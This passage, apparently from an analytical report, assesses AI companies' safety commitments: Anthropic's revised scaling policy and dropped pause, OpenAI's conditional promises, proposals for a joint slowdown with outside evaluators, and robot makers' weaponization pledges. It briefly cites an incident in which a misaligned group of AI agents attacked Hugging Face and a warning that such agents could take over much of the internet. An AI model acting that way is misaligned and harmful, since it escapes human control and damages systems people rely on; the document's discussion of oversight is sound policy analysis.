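- *Commitments about competitors.* Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model in certain situations that depend on what its rivals are doing.

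The last of these is what remains of the pause. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its model until it has.

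These rules leave out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Suppose three rivals have highly capable models, and only two can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no lead and one rival is unsafe. It could go ahead with weaker safeguards than two of its three competitors, provided it was trying to catch up.

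The duty to delay also applies only at the AI research threshold. A model that could stand in for a leading weapons scientist would not trigger it unless the model could also transform AI research. Karnofsky describes both the upsides and the downsides of the appendix that contains these rules as "pretty low".

Williams and Freund write that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but note that it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks without explaining why.

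Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It adjusted the AI research threshold and, in version 3.1, added that it could pause even where the appendix didn't require it. In the July text, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This statement is about as hard to check as Schmidt's promise to "seriously think about" unplugging a system.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model has to be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be about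 as harmful as the pandemic. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so it's unclear whether the new threshold is stricter.

The changes to reporting in version 3.4 were also mixed. Anthropic must now show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. In exchange, it must disclose every redaction in the public version.

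### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's official reason is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. It wrote that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the change was a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

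Karnofsky's defense is the most detailed. He led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial interest in the company's success, but his arguments can be judged on their merits.

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set a difficult goal that the company could reach. He argues that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without it, because the work involved many teams with other priorities, and a public goal got them to cooperate. For the next level, however, most people took the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed programs, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have such security ready in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something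 equally drastic. He found that this goal was too far out of reach to create the urgency that ASL-3 had.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite extensive work, including a randomized trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. A company that paused there would have little evidence to show a government. He thinks it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

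The policy also created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, which Karnofsky felt himself. Anthropic's staff knew that if they found a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would force a pause, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good.

The grey-zone argument is the strongest of these because it rests on something that happened. The weakest is Karnofsky's general prediction that no leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for weeks, partly because of its Critical threshold. Karnofsky could fairly say that such a short delay was not significant, but a written threshold does seem to have slowed a leading company while its rivals kept working.

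### What people had relied on

Many critics agree that Anthropic was right to change the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old one "obviously unworkable" but complains that people had made decisions because of it. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Another commenter writes that people chose careers because of the promise.

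Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. In one of the few public examples, from 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the company had said when it would pause, and wrote that the conditions were "very clear". He now says he meant that the policy's lines were clear, and that he never claimed they would not change. This is a fair reading of his words, but it would not have reassured the critic, who wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop.

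Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, goes further and concedes that the company and many of its staff made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Anthropic's own documents support the complaint. Thomas says staff were widely discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025, and Karnofsky started pushing for it in February. On March 31, Anthropic published version 2.1, which described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. A job applicant who read that in April could not have known that the person working full-time on the policy wanted to drop the commitment. Anthropic may not have decided yet, but it could have said it was reconsidering.

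Critics also say that Anthropic changed the policy just as it began to constrain the company. Some evidence supports this. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, and it removed that threshold two weeks later. But crossing it would only have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, not to pause. Anthropic had published a report on that subject for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10. Its models had not yet reached the thresholds that could have forced a pause, though they were perhaps less than two years away.

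Gallagher sees the rewrite as a prediction come true. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers who pay for enormous training runs would not accept promises that cut into their returns. They were right about the pause, since Anthropic dropped the part of its policy that could have stopped its work. But it has so far kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which are also inconvenient because they use computing power, make its work somewhat more expensive, and sometimes block paying customers.

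Mowshowitz identifies a less obvious loss, which is that Anthropic can now be the first company to pass a threshold without the safeguards, as long as its lead is too small or too uncertain to trigger the appendix. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards only if another company was passing a threshold without them. He still thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the old promise later.

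### Drop the trigger or change the judge?

Karnofsky's point about pressure is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models. If Anthropic's employees had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, they would have been stopping their own employer, in which many of them own shares. An outside laboratory that earned the same fee whatever it found would be under much less pressure. By itself, then, the point supports keeping the thresholds and having someone else decide whether a model has crossed them.

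An outside judge would not solve the problem of rivals, however. Suppose that an independent body had honestly ruled in 2027 that a Claude model needed protection against state-backed thieves. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on, which was the situation it wanted to avoid. Anthropic therefore needed its argument about rivals to justify dropping the pause, and the argument about pressure added little.

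The two problems have separate solutions. Anthropic could have kept its thresholds, let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed one, and changed only the consequences. For example, if the outsiders ruled that a model had crossed a threshold, the board could have had 30 days either to pause or to publish a signed statement that the model was not adequately protected and that the company was going ahead because of its rivals. Anthropic would then have had no unilateral duty to stop, and its staff could not have avoided the statement by finding the model harmless.

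Version 3.0 requires Risk Reports to discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds, and the consequences of saying so are now mild enough that employees should find it easier to be candid. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. A company that justifies a risky model by pointing to its rivals also still has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous those rivals are. Williams and Freund saw this incentive as a flaw in keeping the pause and relying on its escape clause. It also applies to the new reports, although the board and the Trust must now approve such arguments.

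Karnofsky gives several reasons for not requiring outside review sooner. There are few qualified reviewers. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might serve as reviewers. If a reviewer reached an unreasonable conclusion from confidential information, the company could hardly dispute it in public. Anthropic was nevertheless voluntarily seeking an outside review of its first report under the new policy.

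These obstacles are reasons to start building such organizations early. Williams and Freund suggest that a firm commitment to work with the organizations would help by showing demand for them. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME he was concerned that dropping thresholds that can halt development might mean danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Risk Reports could document every step of that rise without specifying when to act.

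### Telling a revision from an evasion

An honest revision and an evasion can look identical on the page, so outsiders have to look at how the company made the change.

People who rely on a promise need to hear about a change before it takes effect, but Anthropic only requires itself to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 took effect the day it was published, though staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months before that.

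The company should also give reasons specific enough to dispute. Karnofsky's post easily does this, but the removal of nuclear weapons from the list came with no explanation.

The timing of a revision matters because a company that changes a rule a week before a release knows which model will benefit, while one that changes it years before it applies can't be sure whom the change will help. If the new rule is less strict than the old one, the company should say so plainly.

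| Anthropic's revision | Reasons | Timing | At least as demanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: general duties replace fixed tests | Detailed | Seven months before ASL-3 | Partly: a heavier burden of proof, but fewer fixed requirements |
| March 2025: no more defining the next level in advance | Brief | Less than two months before ASL-3 | No |
| May 2025: narrower security standard | Brief | Eight days before ASL-3 | No |
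| February 2026: no unilateral pause | Detailed, with gaps | Before any model required a pause, on Anthropic's account | No on pausing, yes on reporting |

By these tests, Anthropic's small change to its security standard in May 2025 looks more like an evasion than its large change in February 2026. Anthropic announced the end of the pause openly in February, explained it at length and accepted a week of bad headlines. It had described the security change as an amended footnote and applied the narrower standard to a new model eight days later. xAI's deletion of its limit on lying was worse than both changes, because two of its models had already exceeded that limit.

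Anthropic could make future revisions easier to trust by adding a waiting period. A change that loosened a requirement would take effect 90 days after publication and would not apply to models already in testing. Under this rule, the security change of May 14, 2025, would have taken effect on August 12. Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard for Opus 4, hold the model back, or explain publicly why it could do neither.

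Karnofsky would probably object to a 90-day waiting period, since he already found the policy too hard to change and wants future revisions to be easier. The wait would sometimes keep a harmful rule in force for three more months. But it would not delay changes that made the policy stricter. Anthropic spent about a year preparing version 3.0, and another 90 days would have given outsiders time to find the gap in the rules about competitors before those rules took effect.

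## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since February 2026, Anthropic's duty to delay a model has depended on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI made a stronger promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would stop competing if a safety-minded rival was about to build AGI. Most later promises require less of the company. Some let it lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and others don't require it to slow down until its rivals do.

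### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

When OpenAI published its Charter, it was a young nonprofit worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the commitment would typically apply once the project had a "better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

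The action OpenAI promised is drastic and fairly clear. The trigger includes a number, but two well-informed people could put the same project's chances at 30% and 70%, and OpenAI did not say whose estimate would count or who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned. Because the promise covers only a project that gets close to AGI "before we do", OpenAI could also avoid it by believing that it was ahead.

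If people inside the industry are right, the timing condition may already have been met. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that frontier labs were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Neither statement gives a probability, but if several labs are that close, at least one of OpenAI's rivals probably has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. In September, Brockman said he believed OpenAI had already reached AGI. If he is right, no rival can now reach it first, though one may well have met the timing condition before then.

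OpenAI has said little about how it would apply the clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of any rival's chances or named a rival that would qualify.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on April 26, does not include the promise. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before proceeding. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI may not have meant to withdraw the clause. Altman also promised in *Our principles* to be transparent about when,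 how and why the company's principles change, but he did not say there whether this one had.

There is a decent argument for dropping the promise. If OpenAI closed its program and helped Anthropic, one company would have the combined talent and computing power of two, which would conflict with Altman's first principle of resisting the concentration of power. But he did not make this argument about the Charter. The verdict is "cannot be judged" because OpenAI alone would decide which rivals deserved its help, and it has not told anyone how it would decide.

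### Doing less when a rival does less

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

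Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's policy does cover critical-risk models, but it sets stricter conditions that Fortune's summary leaves out.

These conditions still allow a company to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, OpenAI and another careful company are both at 80, and a careless rival releases a comparable model at 30. If both careful companies have this clause, each could drop to 31 and truthfully say that it was more protective than the careless one. Only the condition about overall risk might stop them, and each company would judge for itself whether it met that condition.

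The reasoning behind the clause is sound for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to make a weapon, OpenAI's filters will inconvenience biologists without doing much to stop terrorists. The reasoning doesn't work for a model that might escape or attack someone on its own initiative, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. If two companies each run an independent 5% risk of such an incident, the chance of at least one is 9.75%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a poor reason to relax the safeguards against misalignment.

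Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. It could therefore judge weaker safeguards sufficient because of what rivals had released. OpenAI would then not have to announce an adjustment or show that it was still ahead of anyone. OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause in public, and it justified releasing Astra by citing its own safeguards.

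Google DeepMind and Meta built similar conditions into their frameworks of February 2025. Google DeepMind presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It did not commit to announcing when it did not adopt a safeguard for this reason. Meta's threshold depended on whether a model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enabled the attack, Meta's might never reach the threshold, and Meta would have no safeguards to lower because its framework would not have required any.

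### The calls for a joint slowdown

In 2026, leaders of AI companies began to say they would slow down, or would like to, if others did. Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause if others joined. In June, Anthropic proposed a global slowdown because it thought AI systems would soon be able to build their own successors, according to *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* (Moon, 2026). A July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its signatories included the chief scientists of two competing companies, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

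The most detailed plan came in September, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He worried that such a group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

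Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law might otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

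Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research.

In a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), Altman agreed about pacing and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI took one expensive step alone by postponing its stock market listing while it continued its safety work. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed only in general terms that development should slow down.

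At the end of September, the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with Brockman, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Its basic principle, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company would monitor its models and have an internal team check that the controls worked. This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's second step, in which companies would be held to common limits. Anthropic refers to a White House accord, apparently the same document, in which the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

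On November 30, Altman and Brockman returned to common limits with their proposal based on perplexity.

| Call in 2026 | What would start the slowdown | What would end it | Who would judge | What the company would do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Others joining a pause | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing specified |
| Amodei, September | Agreement among companies, then governments | Adequate time to make models safe | Outside evaluators | Admit the evaluators |
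| Joint commitment, September | No slowdown reported | Does not apply | Mostly the companies | Monitor its own models |
| Altman and Brockman, November | A model nearing an agreed limit | Proof of adequate safeguards | Not settled | Publish its perplexity figures |

Amodei believes the dangerous acceleration has already begun, so his plan now depends on other people agreeing, and no longer on AI reaching some new capability.

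### Why each company prefers to continue

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B are competing for a market worth 100. They split it evenly if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, the faster company gets 80 and the slower one 20. A catastrophe would cost each company 200. Its probability is 20% if both continue, 15% if one slows down and 5% if both do. If both continue, for example, each company gets 50 from the market and has an expected loss of 40 (20% of 200), which leaves 10.

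| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −10, B gets 50 |
| A continues | A gets 50, B gets −10 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows down, A gets 50 by continuing and 40 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 10 by continuing and loses 10 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 10 each, although they would get 40 each if both slowed down.

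Now suppose the two companies agree to slow down and let evaluators inside. If the evaluators catch one company cheating, the other immediately speeds up again, which leaves both with 10. A company that cheats gets 50 if it isn't caught and 10 if it is. With a 25% chance of getting caught, cheating averages 40, the same as keeping the agreement. If evaluators would catch more than a quarter of cheaters, a company does better on average by keeping the agreement.

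They have to catch the cheater quickly, however. If they catch it only after it has made half its gains, it gets 30 instead of 10, and they need to catch more than half of cheaters.

A partial slowdown makes cheating less tempting. Suppose a company that eases off a little while its rival doesn't keeps 45% of the market instead of 20%. The risk is 18% if one company eases off and 10% if both do, since most of the danger comes from whoever is moving fastest. If both ease off, each gets a payoff of 30. A company that carries on at full speed while its rival eases off gets only 19, so it would rather join in. A company also loses little by going first, since easing off alone gives it 9 instead of the 10 it would get if neither eased off.

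Amodei makes much the same argument about agreements between countries. He thinks that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer. This depends on how much a small lead is worth. In this example, continuing at full speed is the better choice if it would win more than 66% of the market. If AI systems are building their successors, a lead of a few weeks could grow large enough to do that. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make a slowdown harder to agree on, even though it is also a reason to want one.

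### Did the evaluators get in?

Altman and Amodei both promised employee-like access for outside evaluators, the only part of the September plan that needed no one else's agreement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access matters because outsiders had often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

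Anthropic acted first. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still freely share its overall conclusions about risk, and a rival that trusted METR might need only a yes or no before agreeing to slow down. The redactions would be a serious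 problem if rivals needed to see the evidence itself.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which will be another evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in a partnership may find it hard to publish bad news about its partner. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

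Judging by its own description of the evaluators' access, Anthropic has kept its promise so far. Amodei promised them access but did not promise that the public would see everything they saw.

OpenAI took longer and gave less. In September, it published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, which included giving it time to fix problems before they published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

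One of the four, the nonprofit Transluce, has said outright that it did not get what Altman promised. It writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though those are the models a company would use if it were secretly speeding up. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

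Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI, still under "scoped rules of access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees at all.

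METR's assignment at OpenAI looks more promising. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will examine misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's assignment looks least like an outside check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. This is a fair defense of starting small, and Altman never set a deadline. But he had said that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, which started giving broader access a month earlier. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists, but points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention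 Altman's stronger pledge. The verdict on that pledge is "kept in part".

### Realistic or unfalsifiable?

People who defend conditions about rivals say these conditions reflect the situation companies are in. A company that slows down alone gives up money and influence and, in the example above, lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points. Martin adds that many people in the industry think someone will eventually build any technology that is possible, so they see an indefinite pause as impractical. On this view, a leader who says "I will if they will" is being honest and giving rivals useful information. If every leader says it publicly, a government that wants to broker an agreement knows it has willing parties.

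Critics can reply that nobody could catch a company breaking such a promise. If Hassabis would pause only when everyone else did, then Google DeepMind and every other company that said the same need not pause as long as one company anywhere refuses. The more companies a leader includes in the condition, the less likely the leader is to have to pause. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining, all five will join only 33% of the time. With ten rivals, the figure is 11%.

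Both companies in the payoff table could sincerely promise to slow down if the other did, and both could continue forever without breaking that promise because neither slowed down first. Their behavior would look the same if both were lying.

The critics are right about the promises as worded, but a condition about rivals doesn't have to be this loose. Amodei could write, for example:

> If METR confirms by March 1 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have accepted the same limit on their largest training runs, Anthropic will keep to that limit for six months. Anthropic may resume larger runs earlier only if METR reports that one of the other three companies has broken the limit.

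This specifies the rivals, the judge, the deadline and the end of the slowdown. Anthropic would still not have to slow down alone. But if the other three accepted and METR confirmed it, everyone would know on March 2 whether Anthropic had kept its word. It would also be clear if one of the three had refused, and which one.

The exchange over evaluators shows that a promise tied to a rival's conduct can also raise standards. Anthropic made its commitment without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised, but outsiders can see the shortfall because they can compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

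## Robots and autonomous weapons

Evaluators may need months inside an AI company to find out whether it is keeping a promise. Promises about robots can be easier to check, because most are unconditional bans and anyone can see a rifle mounted on a robot. But outsiders often can't tell who armed the robot or whether its maker knew.

### The 2022 letter

In October 2022, six robot makers published an open letter against arming their products. ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* lists the signatories as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, the best-known robot dog, and Unitree sells much cheaper ones. The six companies were reacting mainly to hobbyists who armed robots. Robert Playter, chief executive of Boston Dynamics, complained of "makeshift efforts by individuals" to do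 so, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies pledged not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they were "not taking issue" with existing technologies that governments use for defense and law enforcement. This probably refers to technologies such as tanks and drones, but a company that sold robot dogs to an army could try to use the statement to defend the sale.

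The signatories did not say what they would do if a customer armed a robot anyway. They could have promised to stop selling to that customer, or to withhold spare parts and software updates. Gizmodo reported that Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid using its robots to harm people. This puts the company in a stronger position than the letter does, although it would still have to find out that a customer had broken the terms.

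### Whose robots were they?

Soldiers have since armed Unitree's robots several times.

| Date | What happened | Unitree model |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a robot dog | Go1 |
| May 2024 | Chinese troops used a robot dog with a rifle in a drill with Cambodia | Probably the B1 |
| April 2025 | A Chinese military video showed a robot dog shooting at a target | Go2 |
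| July 2025 | A college in Chongqing showed two robot dogs in a military exercise, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher | Not specified |
| Summer 2026 | An armed robot on wheeled legs appeared in joint drills in Mongolia | AS2-W |

The last case comes from Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*.

Reports disagree about which robot model was used in the Cambodian drill. CNN (2024) described a remotely operated robot that led infantry into a simulated building. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* called it a Go2 and said Unitree's name was visible on its side. Michael Martina of Reuters identified the robot firing the rifle as a modified B1. The reports probably differ because there were two robots. Janes, a defense publication, gave their weights as about 15 and 50 kilograms, which match the Go2 and the B1. The smaller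 one sent back reconnaissance footage, so the larger one probably carried the rifle.

After the 2024 drill, Unitree denied selling to China's military. In August 2025, it said it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers*. Unitree did not respond when Reuters asked for comment in August 2026.

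Unitree's account could be true. A Go2 costs $1,600, and any buyer can attach something to it. The Marines did this with a Go1, and there is no suggestion that Unitree helped them. Unitree may also be legally barred from disclosing anything it knows about the military's use of its robots. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation told Kharon, a firm that investigates security risks in business, that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would make such disclosure illegal.

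The evidence is worse for Unitree on its promise to review customers. Kharon examined Chinese procurement records and found at least eight university customers with licenses for classified defense research or manufacturing. In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the letter, another customer, North University of China, stated that it was buying from Unitree for "weapon science and technology" applications. The university may have bought through a dealer, and Unitree may never have seen the documents, but a review of customers' plans should have caught this purchase.

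Unitree could also have afforded such a review. It sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and spending an hour checking each sale would take about ten full-time employees. Investors valued the company at about $9 billion in August 2026. The review would need fewer staff than that, since a family buying one robot doesn't need the same scrutiny as a weapons laboratory. Checks at the point of sale would not stop an army from buying robots secondhand or through a front company, but they would make it harder to buy hundreds.

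Chinese troops now use Unitree's robots for more than displays. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* reports that since 2024, the Chinese army has introduced modified Go2s and other robots across all its major formations in the west of the country. By then Unitree knew from television that soldiers were arming its products. Its published replies do not mention two steps it could have taken, which were to stop supplying universities that design weapons and to trace the serial numbers of robots that turned up with guns.

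The verdict on Unitree's pledge is "cannot be judged". Nobody has shown that the company armed a robot or knowingly helped anyone else do so. The pledge also requires Unitree to review customers' intended uses only "when possible", which excuses almost any failure to review them. But the evidence suggests that Unitree either did not ask some customers how they planned to use the robots or did not act on their answers.

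The letter could not have kept armed robot dogs off the battlefield even if all six companies had followed it. Ghost Robotics, an American company that didn't sign, demonstrated a robot dog with a custom gun in 2021 and has shipped about 1,000 robots, mostly to military and government customers. Its chief executive at the time of the letter said the company would not dictate how governments used its robots, though it would sell only to the United States and its allies. This promise is narrower than Unitree's, but Ghost Robotics can keep it by checking where each order is going.

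### Humanoids in uniform

Brett Adcock, the founder of the humanoid maker Figure, went further than the letter's signatories. He told an interviewer around 2023 that Figure would do "no military work ever", according to New Atlas' *Getting philosophical with future robot overlord Brett Adcock*. Armed forces had already contacted the company, and he said it didn't answer them. He called the rule part of Figure's corporate mandate. He also thought humanoids would probably be well suited to warfare. If he is right, Figure could lose some business by keeping the rule.

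A reader commented under the interview that a civilian company could buy a thousand humanoids and resell them to an army. Adcock's rule covers whom Figure deals with, and he didn't mention resale. Figure could close most of this gap by leasing its robots or requiring buyers to get its permission before reselling them. The verdict is "not yet tested", since no public report has shown soldiers using a Figure robot.

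Foundation, another American startup, has made the opposite choice. Its *Master Plan* contrasts the company with American humanoid makers that have committed to non-weaponization, and includes defense among the jobs its robots are for. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told WIRED that the company planned to give its humanoids lethal capabilities soon. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Foundation had a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers.

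China matters more than either company because its manufacturers shipped about 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese military notices, studies and other records. In one study, researchers modeled an assault in which six robots and troops cleared a building room by room, using equipment the researchers thought could be available in five to ten years. The army issued a tender for a humanoid in May 2025, but Baptista couldn't establish who, if anyone, won it. He found no evidence that China had given an armed humanoid to an operational unit.

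Humanoid makers therefore still have time to decide what they would do if a customer armed one of their robots. Writing that rule will probably be easier now than after an army has become their largest customer.

### Can you outrun it?

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021, he said the company was designing it so that a person could run away from it and "most likely overpower it". The planned robot would weigh 125 pounds and have a top speed of five miles an hour, a gentle jog for most adults.

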